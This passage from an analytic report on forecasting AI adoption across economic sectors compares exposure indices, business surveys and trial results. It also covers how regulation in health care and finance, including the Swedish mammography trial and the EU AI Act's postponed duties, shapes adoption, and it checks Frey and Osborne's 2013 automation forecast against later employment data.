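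Most of this agreement comes from the top four places, which the same four sectors hold in both rankings. Among the other 13 sectors, ranked on their own, the correlation is only 0.22. These exposure scores therefore identify the leading office-based sectors well but are a weak guide to the order of the rest. The sample is also small enough for a single sector to matter a lot. Leaving out mining would raise the overall correlation from 0.63 to 0.72.

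Mining's ranks differ most, by nine places, followed by those of health care (seven), utilities (five and a half), administrative services and arts (five each), and manufacturing (four and a half). A difference of several places can still be a small difference in use. Health care ranks sixth in use and manufacturing and utilities tie for tenth, but their rates are only 5.5 percentage points apart. The Economic Innovation Group puts the standard error of each sector's rate at about 1 to 3 points, so some sectors in the middle could easily swap places in the next survey.

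### Why the same sectors come out on top

Information, finance and professional services lead on exposure, firm use and worker use because much of their work is reading, writing and analysing data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked US workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. The highest rates were for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%). By occupation, use reached 87.3% among computer and information research scientists and 79.7% among personal financial advisers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that exposure strongly predicted which European workers used AI, even after controlling for computer use.

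Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the index. The Eloundou ratings that count only tasks a chatbot could speed up by itself (d = 0) were among the weakest predictors. For ratings made in 2023, a weight of zero on software-dependent tasks therefore seems too low, even for predicting current use.

The order of the three leaders is less certain. Information had the highest BTOS rate in both May and July 2026, but its rate fluctuated. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports 45% in late March, the rate was 39.7% in early May, and the office provider WeWork reports 43.7% in July. WeWork also puts professional services at 37.6% and finance at 36.0% in July. That 1.6-point gap is too small to rank the two, and education was slightly ahead of finance in May.

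The information sector's lead may be clearer when sectors are ranked by how deeply companies use AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* used a language model to grade each company's adoption from its annual reports. In 2025, 11% of the companies had made AI a core part of their business, and about two thirds of those were technology firms. The study found no link between adoption and revenue per employee, so ranking sectors by productivity may produce a different order.

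### Four causes of disagreement

When two methods rank a sector differently, one of them may be wrong, but there are four other common explanations. The methods may measure different outcomes, such as time saved and sales. They may use different weights, so that one counts firms and the other workers. The sector may contain very different businesses, with each method mostly picking up a different part. Or a barrier may keep people from using AI where it would help.

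| Possible cause | How to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | Measure the same outcome with both methods | The rankings agree |
| Different weighting | Recalculate both rankings with the same weights, such as numbers of workers | The rankings move closer together |
| Variation inside the sector | Compare subsectors and firms of different sizes | The conflict appears in only some of them |
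| Real barriers | Compare people in different sectors who do the same task and would gain equally from AI | People in one sector still use AI less |

Variation inside a sector is often the easiest to test for, because the Census Bureau publishes BTOS rates by subsector and by firm size within each sector. Real barriers are the hardest to test for, because low use could also mean that AI is less useful in that sector than its exposure score implies.

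### Health care: high use, low exposure

Health care ranks 13th on exposure but sixth on firm use, and the main reason is probably variation within the sector. Kent Applied reports that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. The BTOS rate counts each firm equally, so the many small practices strongly influence it. Measures based on job advertisements give more weight to employers that hire many nurses and care assistants.

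Surveys of workers agree more closely with the exposure scores. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) covers a Census Bureau household survey from March 2026, in which health care workers reported less AI use at work than people in other occupations. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was widest for generating ideas, followed by administrative work. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses used AI, and nobody reported using it to collect specimens from patients or prepare treatment areas.

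If only the doctors in a practice use AI, the sector can have many firms that use it but relatively few workers who do. One test would be to score job advertisements from doctors' offices separately. If those advertisements were about as exposed as the ones in professional services, variation within the sector would explain most of the conflict.

Health care's high rank for firm use also overstates its lead. Its average lead over all US businesses shrank from 2.9 points in the 12 weeks around the end of 2025 to 1.8 points in the 12 weeks to early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's figures. In the survey for the two weeks to 1 November, the second to use the term "Super Intelligence", the lead was 0.3 points. A forecaster should treat the sector's firms as roughly average users of AI.

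### Manufacturing and mining: high exposure, low use

The most likely cause of the disagreement over manufacturing is how the job-advertisement scores weight occupations. Manufacturing ranks sixth of the 17 sectors in those scores, but Eloundou and colleagues, who used task ratings for whole occupations, found low exposure in both manufacturing and mining. Manufacturers may advertise online less often for machine operators than for engineers, planners and sales staff, so the scores may give operators too little weight. The same problem could explain the even larger disagreement over mining, which ranks eighth on exposure and last on use.

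Weighting the job-advertisement scores by the number of people in each occupation would test this explanation. If manufacturing then fell below wholesale trade, weighting would account for most of the conflict. If manufacturing stayed near sixth place, forecasters would need to look for barriers to using AI, such as machinery that can't easily share data with AI systems. The OECD found that computer and electronics makers have yet to use much of AI's potential, which suggests that weighting may not be the whole explanation.

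The firms' plans also suggest that AI is mainly useful in manufacturers' offices. LendingTree reports that among businesses in all sectors that plan to use AI, 62.8% intend to use it for sales and marketing but only 8.1% for producing goods. A manufacturer with a small office and a large factory may therefore have little immediate use for a chatbot.

Manufacturing and mining seem to have different prospects. Manufacturing had the fastest growth in workers' AI use over the year to November 2025 among the five sectors the Federal Reserve compared. Mining was the only sector in the May BTOS data whose firms expected no increase in AI use over the next six months. It would be risky to predict that mining will catch up just because its exposure score is higher than its use.

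### Retail: low exposure and use, but large gains

Retail ranks 16th on exposure and 12th on firm use. Yet in the trials by Fang and colleagues, a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales at an online retail platform by 16.3%. These results conflict mainly because the methods measure different outcomes.

The chatbot raised sales by offering shoppers help they had not had before. Exposure scores don't measure that because they are based on time saved. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, for example, the researchers' model classified two tasks in an advertisement for a retail sales associate, explaining products and answering customers' questions, as E0. That may be right for a person working in a shop, but it misses the value of a chatbot on a website.

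The trial also covered only one large online platform. To find out whether retail as a whole would gain, researchers could test similar tools at physical shops and smaller retailers and measure sales per worker. They would also need to check whether the extra sales came from competitors.

Investors seem to link AI with retail too. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index for January 2024 to April 2026, and measured how closely each company's share price moved with it. The relationship was most positive in retail and most negative in health and non-durable goods.

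Retail share prices tended to do better in weeks when AI use grew faster. This could mean investors expect retailers to profit from AI, but it doesn't show that retailers have adopted it or already gained from it. The measure also has little in common with task exposure. When Borri and colleagues converted their results into scores for occupations, existing exposure indices explained less than 2% of the variation in those scores.

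The study is stronger evidence about companies than about sectors. The 20% of companies whose share prices moved most positively with AI use later outperformed the bottom 20% by about 0.60 percentage points a week. After the researchers removed the part of returns that companies in the same industry share, the gap was still 0.54 points, so most of it came from differences between companies within industries. A few large companies could also affect retail's position. Amazon, for example, is in the GICS retailing group, but *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reclassified it as a technology company.

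The negative result for health doesn't contradict the BTOS rate for health care either. Stock-market studies usually include drug makers in the health industry, but NAICS does not. Most doctors' offices have no publicly traded shares.

### Evidence of real barriers

Differences between occupations give the clearest evidence of real barriers to AI use. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure scores predicted. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used it. The researchers suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills or face rules on compliance and data privacy. People in jobs with a lot of autonomy tended to use AI more than predicted.

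In their model, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the burden of adopting it, including the effort of learning. Workers may rarely use AI for a highly exposed task because the task has special obstacles, such as confidential data, because they find AI harder to use than other workers do, or because the exposure score overstates the gain. Giving similar workers an approved tool and training would help separate these explanations. If they used the tool and worked faster, that would show that a barrier had limited use, whereas if they used it and saved no time, that would show that the score had overstated the gain.

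A sector-wide barrier could be limiting AI use in utilities. The sector ranks fifth on exposure but ties for tenth on use. Its firms expected use to rise by 5.2 points over six months, which ties with education for the largest expected increase of any sector. That would be consistent with firms starting to overcome an obstacle, but utilities' exposure score may also be too high for the same reason as manufacturing's.

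Firms' stated reasons for not using AI are hard to interpret. LendingTree reports that, of the businesses with no plans to adopt AI, 61.6% said it didn't apply to them, 22.0% lacked knowledge of what it could do, 20.7% had privacy concerns and 2.8% cited legal restrictions. A business that says AI doesn't apply may have tested it carefully or never considered it. The figures also combine all sectors, so they can't show how much legal restrictions matter in the most regulated ones.

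### Why averaging exposure indices adds little

Averaging several indices helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose k indices are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r. Compared with a single index, the typical error of their average is:

relative error = √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

If the indices' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, averaging five indices reduces the typical error by only 8%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 11%. Averaging two measures whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 23%. Adding a second kind of evidence can therefore reduce the error more than adding many indices of the same kind.

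The published indices correlate with one another at about 0.75 to 0.80, but we can't infer r from that, since either accuracy or shared errors could produce the agreement. Their errors probably overlap a lot, because most of them use O\*NET. Varying one index may not help much either; Mouchel and colleagues found that giving their AI raters more context mainly changed the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking.

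More complex ways of combining indices have the same weakness. Yin and Ogut examine an index from the Yale Budget Lab that combines several AI measures using principal components, a technique that finds the main pattern the measures share. If the measures also share an error, the technique can't separate that error from what the measures get right.

Averaging a sector's ranks for exposure and use is also a mistake, because it hides the gap between them. A sector that ranks first on exposure and 17th on use gets an average rank of nine, the same as a sector that ranks ninth on both. AI use in the first sector might grow quickly if a barrier disappears, while the second has no obvious reason to change rank. Exposure, use and trial results should be separate inputs to a calculation, such as an estimate of a sector's cost saving.

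### Which method to use for each forecast

The best method depends on how far ahead the forecast looks and whether it predicts the order in which sectors change, the date of a change or its size.

| Forecast | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of adoption | Average of the last six BTOS surveys | BTOS order, with small changes based on worker use and exposure | Exposure to more capable AI, for broad groups of sectors only |
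| Date of adoption | Recent BTOS growth and firms' six-month plans | S-curves with several ceilings | A wide range, with earlier technologies as the slow case |
| Size of productivity gain | Executives' reports, checked against trials | Trial results multiplied by affected tasks and expected use | Several scenarios, with no single estimate |

Current AI use is hard to improve on as a predictor of how sectors will rank one year ahead. Sector rankings have changed slowly since 2017, and Bick and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 between occupations' rates of AI use in different surveys over nine months. Exposure scores add little over such a short period. Forecasts of the date when a sector will cross a threshold should also allow for survey noise, which can move a sector across it by chance.

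For a three-year forecast, exposure scores and worker surveys can justify small changes to the BTOS order, preferably when they agree. In the May data, wholesale trade was 1.3 points ahead of manufacturing. Manufacturing has the higher exposure score, but fewer of its workers use AI, so there is no strong reason to swap the two. The leading sectors may also keep their lead because workers who use AI for one task start using it for others. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people who do at least some work suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other work.

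The least certain input to a forecast of the gain in three years is how much of the suitable work people will do with AI. A forecaster should calculate the gain for low, middle and high use and compare the results with the 1.4% that executives expect on average, according to Yotzov and colleagues. A much larger forecast needs a specific reason, such as a new service or agents that can take over whole jobs.

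For a ten-year forecast, today's adoption rates are less useful, because by then most sectors may be close to their maximum adoption and AI will be able to do different work. Exposure scores are more relevant, but only if researchers rate tasks against the AI they expect by then, including robots. Even those scores can't show which firms will reorganise or what new services they will sell, so retail could gain more than finance even if finance still has the higher score. A forecaster can reasonably estimate the probability of that, but none of these methods is precise enough to support an exact ranking of all 17 sectors.

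## Adjusting a forecast for regulated sectors

In a regulated sector, laws or regulators control who may do the core work, what tools they may use, or how they get paid. Health care and finance are the main examples. Ranking these sectors lower on the assumption that they will adopt AI late, as forecasters often do, would have been a mistake for finance and only partly right for health care.

### Whether regulated sectors lag

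In the BTOS data for early May 2026, AI use in finance was 14 percentage points above the national rate. Allen reports that under the survey's older question, which counted only AI used to produce goods or services, the rate in finance rose by 127% in the year to September 2025, compared with a median rise of 76% among five large sectors. In the UK government's survey, AI use was 39% in finance and 32% across all businesses, according to Ingham (2026), *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

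By Kent Applied's figures, AI use in health care and social assistance is close to average, at 27.6% in early October 2026 against 24.6% for all businesses. Hospitals are far ahead. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI in 2025. The share using generative AI was 77%, up from 32% a year earlier, when only another 25% planned to start.

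Health care's lag in AI use was easier to see under the older BTOS question. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) found that 8.3% of health care firms used AI in the first months of 2025, compared with 11.6% in finance, 19.2% in professional services and 23.2% in information. Health care's rate was then 36% of the information sector's, and by spring 2026, under the broader question, it was 55%. This increase would make sense if much of health care's AI use is in office work rather than treating patients. But the change in wording raised manufacturing's rate by an even larger proportion, so the pattern isn't unique to regulated sectors.

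### Where a lag does appear

Most rules apply to particular tasks, not to whole sectors. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Two teams in the same bank could therefore run similar models under very different rules. In a hospital, AI can change note-taking and billing years before it changes diagnosis.

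The hospital survey supports this only in part.

| Task | Kind of task | Hospitals that use AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded visits | Administrative | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | Clinical | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | Clinical | 55% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | Administrative | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes | Administrative | 45% |
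| Recommending treatments | Clinical | 41% |
| Requesting an insurer's approval in advance | Administrative | 30% |

*Rates from Richwine and colleagues. The middle column is a rough division.*

As expected, more hospitals use AI for note-taking than for any other task in the table, and far fewer use it for treatment advice. But more use it to interpret images than to suggest billing codes, although image software usually needs a regulator's approval and billing software doesn't. This is probably because developers have been selling AI for images and risk prediction for many years, long enough for products to get through approval. The table shows current adoption, not how long each task took to reach it.

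It also counts hospitals rather than patients, so a hospital that uses AI for one kind of scan counts the same as one that uses it for every scan. And it doesn't show whether AI works alone, which is the use that rules tend to affect most. A hospital can let software mark a suspicious area long before it can let software report a scan that no radiologist has seen. Most hospitals already used AI on images in 2025, but a forecast that AI will report most images alone needs a separate and much later date.

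Measured output may change even later. If AI helps a radiologist find more cancers in the same number of scans, patients benefit, but output measured in scans per hour stays the same. If AI halves the reading time and reading is 10% of the cost of screening, that cost falls by 5%.

Slow adoption of AI in a regulated sector's core tasks doesn't prove that regulation is the cause, because other sectors are slow to adopt it there too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms across the US economy were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing.

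### How rules slow down a task

**Product approval.** In the US, software that analyses medical images usually counts as a medical device, so its maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Most makers get it by showing that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and about three quarters of them are for radiology, so the need for approval doesn't keep specialised products off the market. General-purpose AI is harder to approve because, while a company can test whether its software detects bleeding in brain scans, no single test covers everything a chatbot might say about a scan. A major update can also require a new application unless the FDA has agreed to the planned changes in advance.

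In law, licensing limits the time AI saves more than it limits adoption. US states generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent clients in court. A lawyer can have AI draft a brief but remains responsible for it, and so has to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. If AI cuts ten hours of drafting to one, but the lawyer needs three hours to check the result, the lawyer saves 60% of the time rather than 90%.

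**Liability.** A firm usually can't pass the blame for a mistake to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The sum was small, but medical errors can cost far more. Suppose AI saves $30 of a doctor's time per case and adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $1 million claim. The expected cost of claims is $50 per case, so the doctor is better off without the AI. A slightly more accurate model could reverse that result without a change in the law.

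**Payment rules.** Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $100 per visit and nothing for answering messages. If an AI service let the clinic replace 20 of every 100 visits with messages, the clinic would lose $2,000 of every $10,000 in revenue, even if patients preferred messages. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient would keep its revenue and save its doctors' time. The service could therefore spread quickly among clinics paid per patient and hardly at all among those paid per visit.

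US bank supervisors set the pattern for model-risk supervision in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have each model tested by people who had not built it, to keep monitoring its results, and to do the same for models they buy. If testing a credit model takes six months and the supplier replaces the model every year, the bank can use each version for only six months. US lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is difficult if nobody can explain the model's decision. A chatbot that summarises internal policies raises fewer of these problems. Supervisors can revise such guidance without new legislation, so a forecaster should check the current version.

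**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A lender may therefore not avoid the restriction just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The restriction doesn't stop the lender from using AI to collect and check an applicant's documents.

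**Public procurement.** Where the state provides a service, one public body may decide for a whole region or country. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's Health Service Executive was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, despite rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. Adoption by a single public buyer can stay near zero for years and then jump, rather than follow an S-curve, so a forecast needs to estimate the date of the decision.

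### The Swedish mammography trial

Several of these rules affect breast screening, a core medical task. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

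The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that an early analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. Since the standard procedure takes two readings per mammogram, this means about 88% of mammograms in the AI group got only one.

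Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives final detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With the percentages above, those rates imply about 1.6 and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000. AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would not have been noticed before the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The panel thinks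 most of the benefit is real, because the extra cancers were mainly small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. Still, it is reasonable for a screening authority to want more evidence.

Collecting that evidence is slow. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and counting interval cancers required two more years of follow-up. By the time the full results came out, the software was several generations old.

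Sweden's results also don't transfer directly to other programmes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from England's National Health Service. With 39 months of follow-up, AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32%, not by half, probably because people still had to settle disagreements. The system then ran at 12 sites without affecting care. The new mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a case had to be recalibrated. If each new site needs similar work, a national rollout will take longer than installing the software.

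Practice has changed unevenly. Denmark's Capital Region put AI into routine screening in November 2021, before any large trial had reported. By the European panel's figures, its reading work fell by 34% and its false positives by 32%, although this was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany two independent radiologists must read every mammogram. AI helped them find about 18% more cancers but could not replace either of them, so Germany could not achieve the main saving from the Swedish trial.

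England began its own trial ten months after the full Swedish results. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). England screens about two million women a year, so even if AI examined every mammogram in the trial, it would cover only about one in nine women screened in that time. A national decision based on the results is unlikely before 2030. The Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the trial won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

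The same EU rules govern the approval of medical software in Denmark, Germany and Ireland, so product approval can't explain why one had AI in routine screening in 2021 and another was still exploring it in 2026. Public buyers' decisions and rules about who must read the images are better explanations.

### Other explanations for a lag

A regulated sector can also be slow to adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with regulation, such as a lot of hands-on work, small firms, old computer systems, or little competition.

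Comparing organisations under the same rules shows how much these other factors matter. US hospitals follow largely the same federal rules, yet Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in multi-hospital systems were 12.7 percentage points more likely to use AI than independent ones, after adjusting for other characteristics. Hospitals with records software from Epic, the market leader, were 16.8 points more likely to use AI than those with other suppliers. Large hospitals and those with high profit margins were also more likely to use it. Looser regulation might therefore do little to increase AI use at a small independent hospital with another supplier's software.

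Nursing homes show how much hands-on work matters. They use AI at about half the rate of outpatient care, according to figures from both Nguyen and colleagues and Kent Applied. Both kinds of provider have to follow health privacy law and employ licensed staff, but a chatbot can do little to help someone wash or get out of bed. Health care's low exposure score already reflects some of this, so a forecaster who uses that score shouldn't lower the forecast again for hands-on work.

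Weak competition is harder to separate from regulation, because regulation can cause it. A licence restricts who may do the work, which protects licence holders from cheaper rivals. If they adopt AI slowly, the lack of competitors may be slowing them more than the rule on AI use.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to a direct comparison. They used European Union surveys covering 24 industries in 15 countries between 2021 and 2025 to relate the obstacles firms reported to the share of firms using at least three AI technologies. They grouped the obstacles into costs, legal and ethical concerns (including privacy), and "mismatch", which covers a lack of skills or data, incompatible equipment, or no use for AI.

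| Obstacle | Average of 2021–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.11* | 0.02 |
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.16* | 0.07 |
| Mismatch | 0.03 | −0.27* |

*Change in extensive AI use, in standard deviations, when an obstacle increases by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. From Cette and colleagues.*

Until 2024, industries with more legal and ethical concerns used less AI. In 2025 that link disappeared, and mismatch became the main obstacle. The change is probably not just chance, because the two estimates for legal concerns differ by about 2.2 standard errors if we treat them as independent. More firms reported legal uncertainty in 2025 than before, so the link didn't disappear because firms stopped worrying.

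The study is seriously limited as evidence about regulated sectors. Its 24 industries include neither finance nor health care, where legal obstacles may well be stronger, so it is better evidence about manufacturers and software companies than about banks. Its legal category also mixes regulation with concerns about ethics and data security. Still, it suggests that a legal discount based on surveys from 2023 could be out of date.

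### The reasons firms give

Few firms without AI cite legal restrictions or cost as the reason. In LendingTree's figures, only 2.8% of US businesses with no plans to use AI cited legal restrictions, while most said AI didn't apply to them. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 7% of the state's firms with no such plans cited cost. Ingham reports that 65% of UK non-adopters saw no clear business case. The share of UK businesses that called AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year, so that answer often reflects what a firm knows at the time rather than a lasting obstacle.

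The low US figure for legal restrictions covers all sectors together, so legal limits could still matter a good deal in regulated ones. Suppose finance and health care make up 15% of the businesses without plans, and the 2.8% that cited legal restrictions are all in those two sectors. The share citing them there would then be 2.8/15, or about 19%.

The US figures also cover only businesses that don't plan to use AI. They would exclude a hospital that uses AI for billing but not for diagnosis, so they can't show what is holding it back in diagnosis. The UK survey asked AI users about obstacles, and Ingham reports that 67% of them cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of how to use AI. But that figure describes whole businesses, so it doesn't identify the barriers to using AI for particular tasks, which matter most in regulated sectors.

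### Rules that speed up adoption

The US government used the HITECH Act of 2009 to speed up the adoption of electronic health records. It paid hospitals and doctors to use certified systems from 2011, and from 2015 it cut Medicare payments to those that didn't. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals eligible for the money with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The yearly rise in adoption went from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points in eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points in the others, so the programme seems to have added about 8 points a year.

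This is unusually good evidence that a rule changed the speed of adoption, because both groups were hospitals observed over the same years. Richwine and colleagues note that generative AI has spread through hospitals faster than electronic records did, with adoption rising by 45 points in one year, and without a comparable subsidy. The comparison favors AI, because a hospital can try a note-taking tool in one department but has to replace its entire filing system to adopt electronic records. The subsidy for electronic records also helped prepare hospitals for AI, which now reads and writes those records.

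Payment rules can spread a tool that doesn't work well. In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying extra when radiologists used computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008, radiologists used it for about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 626,000 mammograms and found that the software did not improve accuracy. A forecaster could have predicted adoption from the payment rule, but would have been wrong to predict better diagnosis from adoption.

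In banking, regulation creates work that AI can do. US banks have to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones, which means employing people to review large numbers of false alarms. In December 2018 the main US bank supervisors issued a joint statement encouraging banks to try new methods for this, including AI. They said a failed pilot would not by itself lead to criticism. The statement doesn't show how many banks went on to try these methods, but it gave compliance teams a reason to try AI and some protection if it failed. Colleagues who wanted to use AI to approve loans still had to satisfy the rules on credit models.

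### The EU's postponed rules

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and other matters for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as credit scoring. The later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Those products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act.

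The delay may lead some lenders to introduce AI sooner, because they have more time before the duties apply, and others to wait until they know exactly what they will have to do. Either way, the effect should be small where another rule is the main constraint. For example, a German lender in early 2027 won't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, but it will still have to follow the SCHUFA ruling.

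Both dates fall within a three-year forecast made now. The EU has already moved them once, so a forecast that depends on them should include what happens if the EU moves them again.

### Forecasting each part separately

A forecaster can replace a general discount for regulation with the following steps:

1. Divide the sector's work into administrative tasks, core decisions and hands-on work, and estimate each part's share of paid working time.
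2. For each part, find the binding rule, meaning the one whose removal would actually increase AI use. If a clinic would still lack usable records after the rule disappeared, the rule isn't binding yet.
3. Work out what the rule does. It may ban a use, delay a product, require a person to approve the result, or stop anyone from being paid. A rule that requires approval may hardly affect the adoption rate but greatly reduce the time saved.
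4. Identify who could change the rule and when, then estimate the probability that they will do so before the forecast date.
5. Forecast AI use with and without the change, and weight the two by their probabilities.

The table applies these steps to an imaginary health system three years from now. All the inputs are illustrative, and "AI use" means the share of the work that people do with AI.

| Part of the work | Share of working time | AI use if the rule stays | AI use if the rule changes | Chance of change | Expected AI use |
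|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30% | 60% | 60% | No binding rule | 60% |
| Diagnosis and treatment decisions | 20% | 25% | 55% | 30% | 34% |
| Hands-on care | 50% | 2% | 2% | No binding rule | 2% |

Expected use in diagnosis is 0.30 × 55% + 0.70 × 25%, or 34%. Across all the work it is:

0.30 × 60% + 0.20 × 34% + 0.50 × 2% = 25.8%

If the rule were certain to change, the total would be 30%, so regulation lowers the forecast by about 4 points. Halving the 30% because health care is regulated would give 15%. Most of the gap between this health system and an office-based firm comes from hands-on care, which no change in the rules would affect.

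The forecast total is 24% if the rule stays, which has a 70% probability, and 30% if it changes. The weighted average, 25.8%, is not the most likely result, so it is more useful to publish both totals with their probabilities and to name the decision that would determine which one applies, such as a regulator allowing AI to report some scans without a radiologist.

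## Checking earlier predictions against what happened

The best-known forecast of automation's effect on jobs is 13 years old, old enough to compare with what happened. Forecasts about generative AI are at most a few years old, and many give no date by which to judge them.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET measures, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of automation. They counted occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk.

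When the model was trained on half of the 70 occupations and tested on the other half, it gave an occupation labelled automatable a higher probability than one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels fitted the O\*NET measures, but not that they were right. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the group had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although much of their work is interpreting records and interviewing staff. The headline figure also depends on the probability above which a job counts as high risk. They found that 64% of jobs were at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31% with one of 0.9.

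Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate is hard to check because it has no fixed date. They wrote that the jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Counting from 2013, that means 2023 to 2033, but "perhaps" allows for more time. They also said they were not estimating how many jobs firms would actually automate. If people are still doing all of these jobs in 2033, a defender can say that machines could have done them.

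Their order of occupations is easier to check. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-risk jobs being automated first. They expected the first wave to affect transport and logistics, office support and production, and thought most jobs in management, finance, education and health care would be safe for longer.

Frey and Osborne did not examine effects by industry, but a sector ranking based on their list of occupations would have put transportation near the top and education near the bottom. In the BTOS data for May 2026, 34.7% of education businesses used AI, compared with 7.6% in transportation and warehousing. This isn't a strict test, since their predictions also covered robots and driverless vehicles, but it shows how much a ranking depends on which abilities forecasters expect machines to gain last. Frey and Osborne expected those to be creative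 and social skills, and generative AI has since made progress on both.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

Employment in the high-risk occupations mostly still grew, but more slowly than in the rest. Coelli and Borland found that US employment rose by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations from 2013 to 2018 and by 10.9% in the others. *Oops* (2022), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, extended the comparison to 2021 and found a correlation of −0.26 between an occupation's risk and its employment growth, so risk accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth. Employment rose 16.4% among insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores, and fell 8.9% among recreational therapists, who had the lowest.

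Coelli and Borland also compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with a simpler method from 2003, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. On their own, the probabilities explained 2.4% of the variation in employment growth, while the categories explained 8.2%. The probabilities added no statistically significant explanatory power to a model that already included the categories. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1% over the five years, while the other groups grew by 11 to 12%.

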